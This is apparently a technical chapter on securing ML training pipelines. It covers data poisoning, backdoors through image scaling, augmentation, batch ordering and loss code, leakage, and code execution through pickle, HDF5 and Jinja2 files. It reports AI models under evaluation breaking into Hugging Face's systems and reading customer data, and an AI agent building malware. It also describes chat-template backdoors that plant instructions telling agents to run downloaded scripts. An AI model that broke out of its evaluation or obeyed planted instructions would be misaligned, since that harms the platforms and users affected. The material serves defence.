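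Tabular foundation models, a newer kind of model, create a different weakness. They learn from many tables in advance. An analyst then supplies some labelled rows, called the context, along with the rows to classify, and the model's parameters don't change. In *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested two of these models, TabPFN-2.5 and TabICL, on two sets of network traffic. Ten poisoned rows in a context of 2,000 were enough to make the models classify 96% to 100% of triggered attack traffic as harmless. Accuracy on ordinary traffic hardly changed.

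The trigger set the chosen features to ten standard deviations above average, which is crude enough that a range check would probably catch it. In the same comparison, the attack never succeeded against XGBoost, but only because the team trained that model on clean data. The *CatBack* results show that XGBoost isn't immune.

Attackers who could only choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows went into the context had no consistent effect on accuracy, even when they chose 20% of the context. Nassiri and colleagues tried only one way of choosing rows, which was to pick those closest to the opposite class.

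If the bank adopted such a model, poisoning the context wouldn't change the model's hash, and a proof of training wouldn't cover the context either. The bank would need to sign the context file and check the signature each time the model loads the file, which wouldn't reduce accuracy.

### Leakage

Unlike the attacks described so far, leakage is usually accidental. It occurs when a model gets information during training or testing that it won't have when it makes real predictions. The test score then overstates how good the model is.

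The terminal risk score shows how easily this can happen. Suppose a programmer removes its seven-day delay and includes the payment being scored in the calculation. Every fraud in the test set now has a risk score above zero, because it contributes to its own score. At a terminal with a single payment, the score equals that payment's fraud label. The model does very well in testing but much worse on live payments, where nobody knows the label yet.

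Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, sorted such errors into eight types. Four result from failing to separate training and test data:

- having no test set at all
- preprocessing both sets together
- choosing features with both sets
- leaving copies of the same row in both

A fifth type is a feature that the model shouldn't have, such as a patient's use of blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure. In the other three, the test set doesn't represent real use because it contains older data than the training set, includes some of the same people, or is a biased sample.

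In 2022, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 329 papers affected by leakage in 17 fields. By May 2024, their Princeton University web page, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, listed 648 papers in 30 fields. In computer security, a review of 30 papers had found problems in 22. The total of 648 doesn't show how common leakage is, because Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews that had already found errors.

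Kapoor and Narayanan also rechecked research on predicting civil wars. Every paper that reported a clear advantage for complex models over logistic regression had leakage. After they corrected it, the complex models did not perform substantially better than logistic regression. None of the errors was visible in the papers themselves. One error was filling in missing values using the training and test data together.

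Fraud researchers often make a similar mistake with SMOTE, a method that creates artificial frauds to balance a table. It picks a fraud x and a similar fraud x₂, and adds a new row x + u(x₂ − x), where u is a random number between 0 and 1. If a developer does this before splitting the table, some training rows will lie between test rows, so the model will have trained on rows very similar to those used to test it. *Data Leakage and Deceptive Performance* (2025) describes this as the most common flaw in card-fraud research. *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026) tested the explanation on data about telephone contract cancellations. Applying SMOTE before the split inflated the score, but giving rare rows more weight at the same point did not, because weighting adds no new rows.

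Even with a correct split, a balanced test set is misleading. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2025) reports near-ideal results on one, and warns that precision (the share of alerts that are real fraud) needs more care on real data. A model that catches 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of genuine payments would have a precision of 99% if half the test rows were fraud, but only 15% if 0.2% were fraud.

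Leakage is a security problem because the bank uses a model's test score to decide whether to release it. If one leaking feature gives nearly perfect results, the score will stay high even if poisoning has ruined everything else the model learned. An insider could add such a feature on purpose to get a damaged model approved, although the cases in the survey were errors.

To prevent leakage, the bank should split the data by date, then fit the scaling, missing-value rules and feature selection on the training part only. This will often lower the test score but not real accuracy. Nassiri and colleagues also removed any feature that could classify more than 97% of rows correctly by itself. This removed seven features from one traffic dataset and one from the other, and all the models still scored very highly. They also deleted exact duplicates, which made up 41% of the second dataset. Automatic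 removal could reduce accuracy elsewhere, because a feature may predict that well for legitimate reasons. The bank should treat a high score as a reason to check when each value becomes available.

### Differences between training and live features

A bank usually computes its features twice. A nightly job builds the training table from stored history, and a faster program computes the same features while a customer waits at the till. If the two programs compute a feature differently, its live values mean something different from those the model was trained on. For example, if the nightly job counts all of a customer's purchases on a given day but the live program counts only those made so far, a payment at 09:00 might have a count of 6 in training and 1 in live use. The training count includes later purchases, so this is also leakage, and the test score will not reveal the fault.

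Engineers normally create such mismatches by mistake, but a thief could exploit one. If the live program updates its counts of recent purchases every ten minutes, a thief could make 15 purchases between updates, and the model could receive a count of zero for each. This example and the ones that follow are hypothetical, unlike the experiments on malware detectors.

The bank can prevent mismatches by running the same code in both places, or by saving the features that the live program computed and training on those. Either way, it may lose some accuracy by giving up features that take too long to compute during a payment. Saved features also take months to accumulate. The bank should sign the scaling values and the model together as one artifact, so that nobody can update one without the other.

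Missing values can also create weaknesses. A new terminal has no history, so the feature code has to fill in its risk score. If it uses zero, a dishonest merchant can erase a bad score by registering a new terminal. The median would often be zero too, and criminals can shift the average by adding extreme records. It is better to add a second feature that marks the score as missing, so that the model can learn how risky new terminals are. This will probably cause more false alarms for honest new merchants.

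Many companies keep computed features in a feature store, a shared database that several models read. The bank might use one terminal risk score for its fraud classifier, its credit decisions and its merchant fees, and anyone who can change that score can affect all three. A feature store often keeps past values for training and current values for live use. An employee who sets a terminal's current score to zero immediately makes its next payments look safer, and hash checks on the training table and the model don't detect the change.

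To guard against this, the bank can let only the feature job write to the store and regularly recompute a random sample of live values from the raw transactions. It can also tie each model to a fixed version of every feature's definition, so a colleague's edit can't silently change the model's inputs. These controls don't reduce accuracy directly, but the model won't benefit from an improved definition until the bank retrains it.

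### Collisions in hashed features

A table may contain tens of thousands of merchant names, too many to give each its own feature. Feature hashing assigns each name to one of m buckets, usually by taking the remainder when a hash of the name is divided by m. With 50,000 merchants and 1,000 buckets, about 50 merchants share each bucket, and the model can't tell them apart by name. An honest merchant may get false alarms because a fraudulent one shares its bucket.

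A criminal who can choose a merchant name can cause a collision deliberately. Each new name has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing in the same bucket as a trusted supermarket, so finding a match takes 1,000 guesses on average. SHA-256 would be no safer than a simple hash here, because the attacker has to match only the bucket, not all 256 bits. Severi and colleagues left hashed features out of their attack on real programs because they considered them extremely difficult to control. That judgment is too cautious for any feature where the attacker can choose the name freely, although a new name may also affect other features.

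The bank can mix a secret key into the hash so that outsiders can't work out which names share a bucket. This doesn't reduce accuracy as long as the bank uses the same key in training and live use. The key doesn't prevent accidental collisions, but adding buckets makes them rarer. With about a million buckets, only around 5% of the 50,000 merchants would share a bucket with another merchant, but the model would need more memory and have less data to learn from for each bucket.

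## Preprocessing steps that hide tampering from inspection

Suppose the fraud ring makes its several hundred purchases in a dozen currencies, using the current exchange rate to make each one worth 613.70 in the bank's own currency. The raw export then contains hundreds of different amounts, so an analyst who counts repeated amounts finds nothing odd. The file the analyst inspects is authentic and its hash matches, but the cleaning script converts every amount to the bank's currency before training, so the model learns from several hundred rows with the amount 613.70.

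Preprocessing is any transformation of the data before the model receives them, such as converting a currency, resizing a picture or splitting text into tokens. People and scanning tools usually inspect the stored files, but the model learns from the preprocessed data. An attacker who can make the two differ can get harmful data past a careful review. The bank can catch the ring's trick by repeating the count on the cleaned table, but other kinds of preprocessing leave less obvious traces.

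### How resizing can replace a picture

Most image models accept only one size, so software shrinks larger pictures first. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour resizing, copies one source pixel for each output pixel and ignores the rest. Shrinking a picture from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 256 by 256 this way uses only 6.25% of its pixels. An attacker who overwrites just those pixels controls the whole image the model receives. The other pixels stay the same, so a person who opens the full-size file sees the original picture, perhaps with some faint speckle.

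*Seeing is Not Believing* (2019) demonstrated this image-scaling attack on commercial services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent, without knowing which resizing method each one used. Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, then worked out why so many methods are vulnerable. A resizing program places a small window at evenly spaced points on the source picture and takes a weighted average of the pixels inside it. If each side shrinks by a factor β and the window is σ pixels wide, the share of pixels that affect the result is

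r ≤ σ² / β².

In the versions of OpenCV and TensorFlow examined, σ was 1 for nearest-neighbour resizing, 2 for bilinear and 4 for bicubic. For a fourfold reduction, the limits are therefore 6.25%, 25% and 100%. An attacker can lower the share by submitting a larger picture, which increases β.

To hide a target picture T inside a harmless picture S, the attacker looks for the smallest change Δ that gives the right result after shrinking:

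minimise ‖Δ‖², with every pixel of scale(S + Δ) within ε of T.

To carry out an image-scaling attack, an attacker must know the resizing method and the output size, but doesn't need to know anything about the model. Quiring and colleagues showed attack images to 36 people, and most of the images made for OpenCV and TensorFlow went unnoticed when the resizing reduced each side more than fivefold.

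An image hidden by a downscaling attack appears only if the pipeline shrinks the file to the exact size the attacker planned for. Lohn (2020), in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*, resized 1,000 photographs to 2,000 by 2,000 pixels and hid in each a second photograph that would appear at 299 by 299. A classifier that takes 299 by 299 images identified the hidden photograph 86.6% of the time and the visible one 0.2% of the time. A second classifier, which takes 224 by 224 images, almost never identified the hidden photograph, although its accuracy on the visible ones fell from 71.3% to 34.3%. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company will train can prepare for several sizes. Lohn made one file that shows a sloth at full size, a shark at 299 by 299 and a boat at 224 by 224.

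### Poisoned pictures that look clean

An attacker can use image scaling to hide poisoned images from anyone who reviews a training set. Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, tested two versions of this attack on CIFAR-10 images. They enlarged the images to 256 by 256 pixels, and the training program shrank them back to 32 by 32.

In the backdoor version, the attacker hid a black square in the corner of some pictures so that it appeared after shrinking, and changed the labels of those pictures to a chosen class. With 5% of the training pictures altered, the trigger worked almost every time, and hiding the square did not reduce its success. The hidden square left unusual noise in the corner, which a reviewer would probably miss at a glance but notice on closer inspection. The wrong labels also stayed visible, so a reviewer could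 still notice a dog labelled as a cat.

The other version avoids both problems. The attacker wants the model to misclassify one particular picture Z, say of a dog, as a cat. The attacker takes correctly labelled cat pictures X and blends a faint copy of the dog into each:

X′ = 0.3 Z + 0.7 X.

When a poisoning attack blends a dog into training pictures of cats, a reviewer can see a faint dog in them. A scaling attack hides the blend, so that the stored files appear to show only cats and the blend appears after the pictures are shrunk. Quiring and Rieck couldn't see the added content even on close inspection, and the poisoning worked nearly as well as before. However, the poisoning targets a single picture, so it is much narrower than a backdoor.

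In August 2020, Rieck said in a statement from TU Braunschweig (2020) that nobody had yet reported a real image-scaling attack.

### Safer resizing and its cost

The most direct defence is to use a scaling method that draws on every source pixel. Area scaling does this by averaging all the pixels in each block of the picture. Quiring and colleagues designed attacks specifically against it, which always produced the target picture after shrinking but usually had to change around half the pixels, leaving the target visible in the full-size file. Antialiasing has a similar effect because it widens the window of source pixels used for each output pixel as the reduction grows. In Lohn's test, it cut recognition of the hidden photographs to 0.3%, about chance level.

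Both methods blur the image slightly. Antialiasing lowered accuracy on clean images by about 2 percentage points, and Lohn warned that it can be orders of magnitude slower for large images. A filter that first replaces the vulnerable pixels with the median of their neighbours keeps more detail. It stopped every standard attack that Quiring and colleagues tried and had almost no effect on accuracy. The filter takes longer than plain resizing, but far less time than running a large image model.

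For training, a company can resize the whole dataset once and store the small copies. Reviewers can then inspect the same pictures that the model will receive, as long as no later step changes them.

Many developers never choose a resizing method, so the defaults matter. PyTorch's *Resize* describes torchvision, PyTorch's image library. TensorFlow's *tf.image.resize* covers version 2.0, and R Documentation's *op_image_resize* covers the R interface to Keras 3. The OpenCV and Pillow rows come from Quiring and colleagues and describe 2019 versions, so developers should check their own version's default.

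| Library | Default method | Protected by default? |
|---|---|---|
| torchvision | Bilinear | Yes, with antialiasing on for all inputs since version 0.17 |
| TensorFlow 2.0 | Bilinear | No, antialiasing is off |
| Keras 3 (R interface) | Bilinear | No, antialiasing is off |
| OpenCV 4.1 | Bilinear | No |
| Pillow 6.0, used directly | Nearest-neighbour | No, but its other methods widen the window |

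Torchvision's antialiasing setting has no effect if a developer selects nearest-neighbour resizing. Before version 0.17, the setting was also off by default for tensors, the numerical arrays that training programs use. The same script can therefore be safe on one machine and vulnerable on another with an older version of the library.

### Detecting altered pictures

Safe resizing stops the attack without revealing that anyone attempted it. A company that wants to trace the supplier of the altered pictures also needs a detector. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) describes detection based on the regular grid on which the altered pixels lie. This grid creates peaks at predictable places in the picture's frequency spectrum, which describes the picture as a sum of waves.

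When the attack replaced the whole picture, the best detection method classified every test picture correctly. When the attack added only a small trigger, the best accuracy was 89.8%, and half the test pictures were attacks. Given the reported false-alarm rate of 1.07%, the method must have caught about 81% of the altered pictures. In a dataset of a million pictures with 250 poisoned ones, it would flag about 200 of the poisoned pictures and 10,700 clean ones. A reviewer could tell them apart by looking at the shrunken version of each flagged picture.

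An attacker who knows about the detector can weaken the frequency peaks it looks for. This cut the detector's accuracy on small triggers from 87% to 49%, and the backdoor worked as often as before. Detectors that compare pixels instead of frequencies should be harder to fool, but the researchers argued this from how the methods work and did not test such an attack. They also noted that a trigger spread across the picture might evade the pixel methods meant for small changes.

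### Text cleaning and tokenisers

Preprocessing also changes text between storage and training. In a conference talk presenting the detection study, Quiring (2023) listed tokenising, converting to lower case, stemming (reducing words to their roots) and removing common words as preprocessing steps that attackers can exploit.

In a simple hypothetical attack on web text, the attacker splits a trigger word with an empty formatting tag, so a search of the raw page doesn't find it. The cleaning script then removes the tags and joins the two halves. Full-width letters, a typographic variant used in East Asian text, would work similarly if the script converts them to ordinary letters. An attacker could also replace a Latin "a" with a Cyrillic "а", which looks the same on a reviewer's screen but causes a tokeniser to give the word different tokens.

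Searching the cleaned text as well as the raw text would find the first two tricks. To find the third, a reviewer has to look at the token numbers. An attacker who can edit the tokeniser's vocabulary file could make the model receive a different word from the one in the stored text. Converting the numbers back to text with the same edited file would restore the stored word and hide the change, so the reviewer needs a separate, trusted copy of the vocabulary.

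### Malicious augmentation

The attacks described so far leave something harmful in the stored data, even if it is hard to see. An attacker who controls the training software can attack the model while leaving every stored example clean. Augmentation is a convenient place to do this. It creates varied copies of examples during training, for instance by rotating or recolouring pictures, and many developers use outside code for it.

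Rance, Zhao and colleagues (2022) built three malicious versions of data augmentation in *Augmentation Backdoors*. The simplest rotates some pictures by 45 degrees and changes their labels to the attacker's class, so that rotation becomes the trigger. The second uses a neural network to generate new training pictures. When the network receives a picture of the attacker's class, it sometimes returns a picture of another class with the trigger added, and the training program keeps the original label. Reading the code would not reveal this attack, because the behaviour is in the network's parameters.

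The third version leaves the labels unchanged and produces only pictures that the normal software could have produced. It is based on AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of a picture. Training adjusts a model's parameters according to the gradient of each batch. The malicious code computes the gradient of a poisoned batch on its own model, then searches for blending settings that make clean pictures give nearly the same gradient. Training on these pictures changes the target model's parameters almost as the poisoned batch would have.

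| Malicious augmentation | Dataset | Trigger success | Change in ordinary accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation with changed labels | CIFAR-10 | 100% | +0.2 |
| Rotation with changed labels | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 100% | −0.7 |
| Picture generator | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.7% | −16.0 |
| Picture generator | Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 53.3% | −54.5 |
| AugMix | CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | −4.7 |

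The generator rows are for a version that adds the trigger half the time. It lowers ordinary accuracy so much that a developer would probably discard the model. The rotation attack has almost no effect on ordinary accuracy, but comparing each label before and after augmentation exposes it. That comparison works less well for methods such as CutMix, which joins parts of two pictures and legitimately changes the label. The AugMix attack is the hardest to find by looking at data, but its search takes a noticeable amount of time, and a careful reader of the code would see it.

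### The order of training examples

An attacker can also change what a model learns by choosing when it sees each example. Let θ₁ be the model's starting parameters, η the step size and Lⱼ the loss on batch j. After N batches, the parameters are approximately

θ₁ − η Σⱼ ∇Lⱼ(θ₁) + η² Σⱼ Σₖ<ⱼ ∇²Lⱼ(θ₁) ∇Lₖ(θ₁).

The sum multiplied by η is the same for any order of the batches, but the sum multiplied by η² depends on the order because it pairs each batch with the batches before it. Random shuffling normally keeps this effect from pushing the model in a harmful direction.

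*Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2021) describes an attack that replaces the random order of training examples with a chosen one. The attacker could be in the storage system, the sampling software or the code that fetches data in advance. During the first pass, the attacker observes the data and trains a small substitute model on them, then sorts the examples by the substitute's loss, for instance from easiest to hardest.

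Changing only the order of whole batches lowered test accuracy from 90.5% to 78.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.6% to 51.5% on CIFAR-100, but had almost no effect on a set of news articles. Moving examples between batches did far more damage, reducing the image models' accuracy to chance. Manipulating only the tenth of 100 passes left a model about 3 percentage points less accurate at the end of training. Developers would notice most of this damage but might attribute it to their settings.

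A backdoor is more useful to an attacker. Shumailov and colleagues planted one by drawing 300 random batches of clean pictures and training on the one whose gradient was closest to that of a poisoned batch. On CIFAR-10, a trigger covering the whole picture worked 91% of the time if the attacker could see the model and 68% if not, compared with over 99% for ordinary poisoned data. These are the best results across three batch sizes, and they varied widely with the attacker's target class. A trigger of nine white lines worked 34% and 18% of the time, respectively, compared with 10% for random guessing.

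The backdoor method can repeat some examples and leave others out, so the paper's description of it as a change of order is not quite accurate. Counting how often each example appears in training might therefore expose the backdoor, but it would not expose an attacker who only rearranges batches.

### Altered loss code

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, put the attack in the code that calculates the loss. The attacker writes this code in advance and never sees the data or the finished model. For each batch, the code calculates the normal loss, makes copies of the inputs with a trigger added, gives them the attacker's label, and calculates a loss on those too. It then returns

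α₀ × (normal loss) + α₁ × (backdoor loss).

The attacker can't see the model, so they can't tune the loss weights α₀ and α₁ by hand. The code instead uses the gradients of both losses to set these weights during training, so that the model learns the backdoor without getting worse at its normal task.

On ImageNet's 1.28 million images, a nine-pixel trigger worked 99% of the time and accuracy stayed at 65.3%. A one-pixel trigger worked equally well on a model that already had some training, and accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.9%. The team also made a film-review classifier label almost any review that mentioned the director Ed Wood positive, so nobody has to tamper with a review to set off the backdoor. This trigger worked on 98% of reviews, and accuracy fell by only 0.1 points.

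Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the tests for the loss code in three popular training libraries checked only the shape of its output, not the values. Checking values is difficult because results vary with the hardware. They proposed that an expert review and sign the model's computational graph, a map of the operations that produce the loss. Software then compares the actual graph with the signed one at every training step. The backdoor's extra calculations change the graph, so the comparison fails. This defence works only if the attacker can't also alter the checking software or the code that updates the model.

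### Recording what the model receives

A hash of the stored dataset would still match in all of these attacks on the training software, as would Sentry's hashes, so the bank needs to record more than its data.

| What to record | What a reviewer can find with it |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the preprocessing, augmentation and loss code | Edits made after the code review |
| The version of every library | A changed default, such as torchvision's antialiasing |
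| The random seed, chosen by someone other than the trainer | An order or augmentation that the seed would not produce |
| The example numbers in each batch | Examples that the model saw too often, never, or in the wrong order |
| A hash of each batch after preprocessing | A difference between the data the model received and the output of trusted code |

The hashes of preprocessed batches don't reveal altered loss code, because that code creates its triggered copies after the batches are hashed. To detect the copies, the bank needs the signed graph or a second training run with loss code it trusts.

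Reviewers should also inspect a random sample of the preprocessed data. If 5% of the pictures carry a visible trigger, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 250 pictures in a million do, a sample of 1,000 has a 22% chance. Inspection is therefore likely to catch crude attacks but can easily miss small ones. It also wouldn't help against the AugMix or ordering attacks, in which every picture looks normal.

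Random augmentation makes tampering harder to detect because each run produces different pictures, so there is no single correct hash to compare with. Saving every picture is possible, but ninety passes over ImageNet at 224 by 224 pixels would take about 17 terabytes without compression. Saving a SHA-256 hash of each picture instead would take 3.7 gigabytes, but the hashes are useful only if a reviewer can reproduce the same pictures.

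The training program can compute the random augmentation settings for each picture from the seed, the picture's number and the pass number. The settings then don't depend on how many processors share the work, and a reviewer can recreate any one picture without repeating the whole run. Some augmentation programs round differently on different hardware, so the hashes won't match and the reviewer has to save a sample of the pictures and compare them within a small tolerance.

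As with replayed training, the reviewer must use separately written or carefully reviewed software. Given the same seed, that software would compute blending settings that differ from those of the malicious AugMix code, which would expose the attack. The seed also needs protection, because a trainer who picks it can try thousands and keep the one with the most useful result. The bank could derive the seed from the data, as Choi and colleagues do, but also mix in a random number that an auditor supplies after the data are final.

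If the bank uses SMOTE to add artificial frauds to its fraud table, this adds a random step. For each artificial row, the bank can record the two source rows and the random number that placed it between them. A reviewer can then recompute the row exactly, and check that both sources are real frauds in the training set and that the random seed produces the recorded number. If someone has moved an artificial row away from the line between its sources, it will not match the recomputed row, even if it looks like an ordinary fraud.

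## Data files and loaders that run code

To recompute an artificial fraud, a reviewer first has to open the file that contains it. Several data formats common in machine learning can contain instructions as well as values, and some files run code when opened, so an attacker could take over the reviewer's software before it compares anything. Other formats can make a program read files that the sender has no permission to see.

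### Pickle files

Programmers often save data in Python's built-in pickle format. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object. One instruction imports a function by name, and another calls it with arguments stored in the file. Ordinary files need these instructions to rebuild tables and models, but an attacker can use them to call a function that runs operating-system commands, with a command of their choice as its argument. The command runs while the file is loading, so a schema check on the loaded rows can't stop it.

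PyTorch's traditional model format wraps a pickle, and developers usually save random forests as pickles too. *Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) described two files on Hugging Face whose names suggested fine-tuned weights. When Ali loaded them in a controlled test, they ran shell commands, read sensitive files and connected to outside servers.

Safetensors is the usual safe alternative for neural networks. Its files contain a header listing the name, type, shape and position of each array, followed by the raw numbers, with no way to call a function. Parquet does a similar job for tables. A developer who has to open a PyTorch pickle can use the loader's weights-only mode, the default since version 2.6, which rejects any function outside an approved list. The skops format uses the same approach for random forests. If the bank keeps using pickles internally, it should check each file's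 signature before loading it, because any malicious code would run during loading.

### Loading scripts and custom model code

Publishers of datasets in unusual formats used to include a Python script that turned the files into rows. The loading function downloaded this script and ran it with the user's permissions. Hugging Face removed support for such scripts in version 4.0 of its datasets library, so publishers now have to supply the data in a format the library can read by itself.

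Models can still come with their own code. A configuration file names the Python classes that the model needs, and the library imports them from the repository if the user has enabled trust_remote_code. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a fake language model, published on 24 November, whose Python files stole credentials. These files ran before the library read any weights, so a safe weight format would not have prevented the theft. The first victim was the AI agent that had built the model, which leaked its own keys when it tested the files on its own machine. Five hours later the same account published a second malicious model, which contained no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning for it.

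Users can normally block this code by leaving the setting off. However, *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported flaws in diffusers, a popular library for image-generating models, that let code run anyway. In another time-of-check to time-of-use gap, the library checked the configuration after one download request and loaded the code after another. An attacker who changed the configuration in the roughly 0.3 seconds between them could run unchecked code.

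Another flaw did not depend on timing. If the user named no custom code, the loader turned the empty value into the file name "None.py" and ran that file if the repository contained one, and the check did not cover it. Pinning a commit would probably have prevented the timing attack, since both requests would have returned the same configuration, but a pinned commit could still contain "None.py". Hugging Face fixed the flaws in version 0.38.0 by moving the check to the point where the library loads the code.

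### Configuration templates

A dataset's configuration may use a template instead of listing every file, such as a file name pattern with a list of months to insert. Jinja2, a common Python template engine, evaluates any expression between double curly brackets. In its normal mode, an expression can start from a harmless built-in object and follow its attributes until it reaches a Python function that runs code. Strangers may therefore be able to run their code on a service that renders their templates, an attack known as template injection.

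The simplest protection is to list the file names in full. If the service needs patterns, it can replace a few approved placeholders as plain text, without evaluating expressions. Jinja2 has a sandboxed mode that blocks access to dangerous attributes, but this relies on the sandbox having no flaws.

### Files that refer to other files

HDF5 is a file format for large numerical arrays, widely used in science. An HDF5 file can store the path to a separate file that holds an array's values, so it can describe a large set of measurements without copying them. When a program reads the array, the HDF5 library opens the file at that path with the program's own permissions.

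An attacker can set the path to /proc/self/environ, where Linux lists a running program's environment variables. These often include passwords and access tokens. A server that opens the file and displays its values will reveal its own secrets, without running any code from the file.

Developers have repeatedly overlooked such references. NVD's *CVE-2026-1669 Detail*, in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the same problem in Keras, a library for building neural networks. Keras's developers issued a fix, but INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12480* (2026), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, reported on 1 July that it missed virtual datasets, which HDF5 assembles from parts of other files. OSV's *CVE-2026-66007* (2026) describes a related flaw in Hugging Face's datasets library that did not involve HDF5. A metadata file could point to a file outside the dataset's folder on the user's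 machine.

A program can protect itself by listing an HDF5 file's external references without following them and rejecting the file if it has any. For ordinary file names, it should work out the full path and refuse anything outside the dataset's folder. Someone who needs only the numbers can convert them to a self-contained format, as long as the conversion runs on a machine that holds no secrets.

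### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face runs server programs, called workers, that process uploaded datasets so visitors can browse and search them. Between 9 and 13 July 2026, an intruder used this service to enter Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI identified the intruder as its own models under evaluation.

The company published its detailed account on 27 July in Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to the summary quoted in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the intruder used two methods against the same data loader:

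1. It uploaded HDF5 files whose external storage pointed to files on the worker. The worker read them and returned their contents, which included secrets, access tokens and the worker's source code.
2. It put a malicious Jinja2 template in a dataset's configuration. The worker evaluated the template and ran the intruder's code.

Hugging Face had a list of permitted addresses, but it covered only remote ones, so a path on the worker's own disk passed the check (noze, *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 2026). The stolen source code may have helped the intruder find the template flaw, since both attacks used the same loader.

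Hugging Face's first account, *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026), described the methods slightly differently. It listed two ways of running code, a remote-code loader and the template injection. The later account is more precise on this point, and the HDF5 developers agree that their library ran none of the intruder's code.

In the first account, Hugging Face reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on its site). It also said it had verified that its published packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) were clean. According to noze, the packages and images matched their expected hashes. According to the later account, the intruder had also read five customer datasets, apparently connected with the tests the models were taking. Hugging Face closed the paths the intruder had used to run code and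 changed how its software handles HDF5 references.

These findings come from the company's own investigation, for which it also hired outside specialists. A user with an older copy can check some of them independently. For example, if the bank had kept the hash of its public list of merchant categories from March, it could compare that hash with the hash of a new download.

### The HDF Group's reply

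The HDF Group, which maintains HDF5, objected when people blamed the intrusion on a vulnerability in the format. Its *HDF5 and the Hugging Face incident* pointed out that external storage has been a documented feature since version 1.0.0. The library has no permissions of its own and acts with those of the program that calls it. The Group called the attack a confused deputy problem, meaning that an outsider tricked a trusted program into misusing its authority. Its later *HDF5 was the mechanism, not the vulnerability* corrected a speaker at the Black Hat security conference who had described a flaw in how HDF5 reads datasets.

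The Group is right about where the fault lay, so installing a newer version of HDF5 would not have protected Hugging Face, which had to change its own software. But a feature can work as documented and still be a dangerous default for a service that opens strangers' files. Heber (2026), the Group's executive director, accepted that "working as designed" did not settle the matter and wrote that the incident supported the case for an "untrusted-file profile" that would deny access to outside files by default. Such a setting would be an improvement because developers easily miss one of the format's several kinds of reference, as the incomplete Keras fix shows.

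### Chat templates in language models

A chat template is a small Jinja2 program that comes with a language model. It turns a conversation into the exact text the model receives, adding markers that show who wrote each message. GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, normally stores the template in the same file as the weights. Software that runs the model applies the template before every reply.

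Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can put a backdoor in this template without changing the weights. When a trigger phrase appears in the conversation, the template adds hidden instructions to the text. Otherwise, the model behaves normally. The researchers tested the attack on 18 models and four programs for running them. A proof of training would not cover the template.

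Programs written in C++ usually render these templates in a restricted engine that can't run operating-system commands. That prevents the kind of attack used on Hugging Face's worker, but a template can still add malicious text to the prompt, because adding text is its normal function. Users can protect themselves by reading the template or supplying one they have already reviewed. They should read the copy in the downloaded file, since Pillar Security found that an attacker can make the repository's web page show a clean template while the file contains a malicious one.

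### The scan of 3.27 million repositories

On 26 November 2026, a researcher at the security project Malspark scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for malicious templates and hidden data. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reported five malicious models from two accounts, downloaded 2,428 times in total. The title misleadingly treats downloads as victims, since one person may download a file several times and many people who download a model never run the attacker's command. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

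Three of the models came from the account timdedid. If the user's latest message contained "What is", the template added a false system instruction telling an AI agent to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the model obeyed and the agent had permission to run commands. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

The other two models came from an account called Mir2k, which hid a Windows program after the weights in each file. A GGUF file's header gives the position and size of every tensor, or array of weights. Software that loads the model reads only those tensors, so both models ran normally. The program could steal browser passwords, record keystrokes and watch through the webcam.

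Mir2k uploaded the files on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates, according to KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026). On 26 November the account replaced the templates with ones that instructed the model to begin every answer with a line of PowerShell, the Windows command language. If a user ran that line, it found the model file on the disk, extracted the hidden program and started it. Loading the model alone did not start the program.

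Suppose a bank employee had downloaded one of these models on 25 November and pinned its commit. Later downloads would have returned the same file with the harmless template, so the model would never have printed the command. But that file already contained the hidden program, so its hash would have matched on every check. An employee who first pinned the model on 27 November would have pinned the malicious template too.

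Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. On that day KIberblick found one of the timdedid models still available from Ollama, another service for distributing models. It recognised the file without downloading it, because the SHA-256 hash in Ollama's listing matched a hash Düzgün had published. Hashes are good for finding exact copies of known malware, but an attacker can avoid detection by hash by changing one byte.

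### How much the defences help

The table compares four common defences. An isolated worker here means a separate program, without credentials or network access, that opens a file and converts it for the rest of the pipeline.

| Attack | Isolated worker | No remote code | Format allow-list | Scanning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious pickle | Limits the damage | No effect | Blocks it if pickle is excluded | Catches some |
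| Custom model code | Limits the damage | Blocks it, unless the check has a flaw | Blocks it if Python files are excluded | Unreliable |
| HDF5 file that points to local files | Leaves little to disclose | No effect | Blocks it if external references are excluded | Works if the scanner lists references |
| Template injection in a configuration | Limits the damage | No reliable effect | Works only if it covers templates | Works if the scanner examines templates |
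| Program hidden in a GGUF file | No effect if the user runs the command elsewhere | No effect | Blocks it if extra bytes are excluded | Ordinary scanners missed it |

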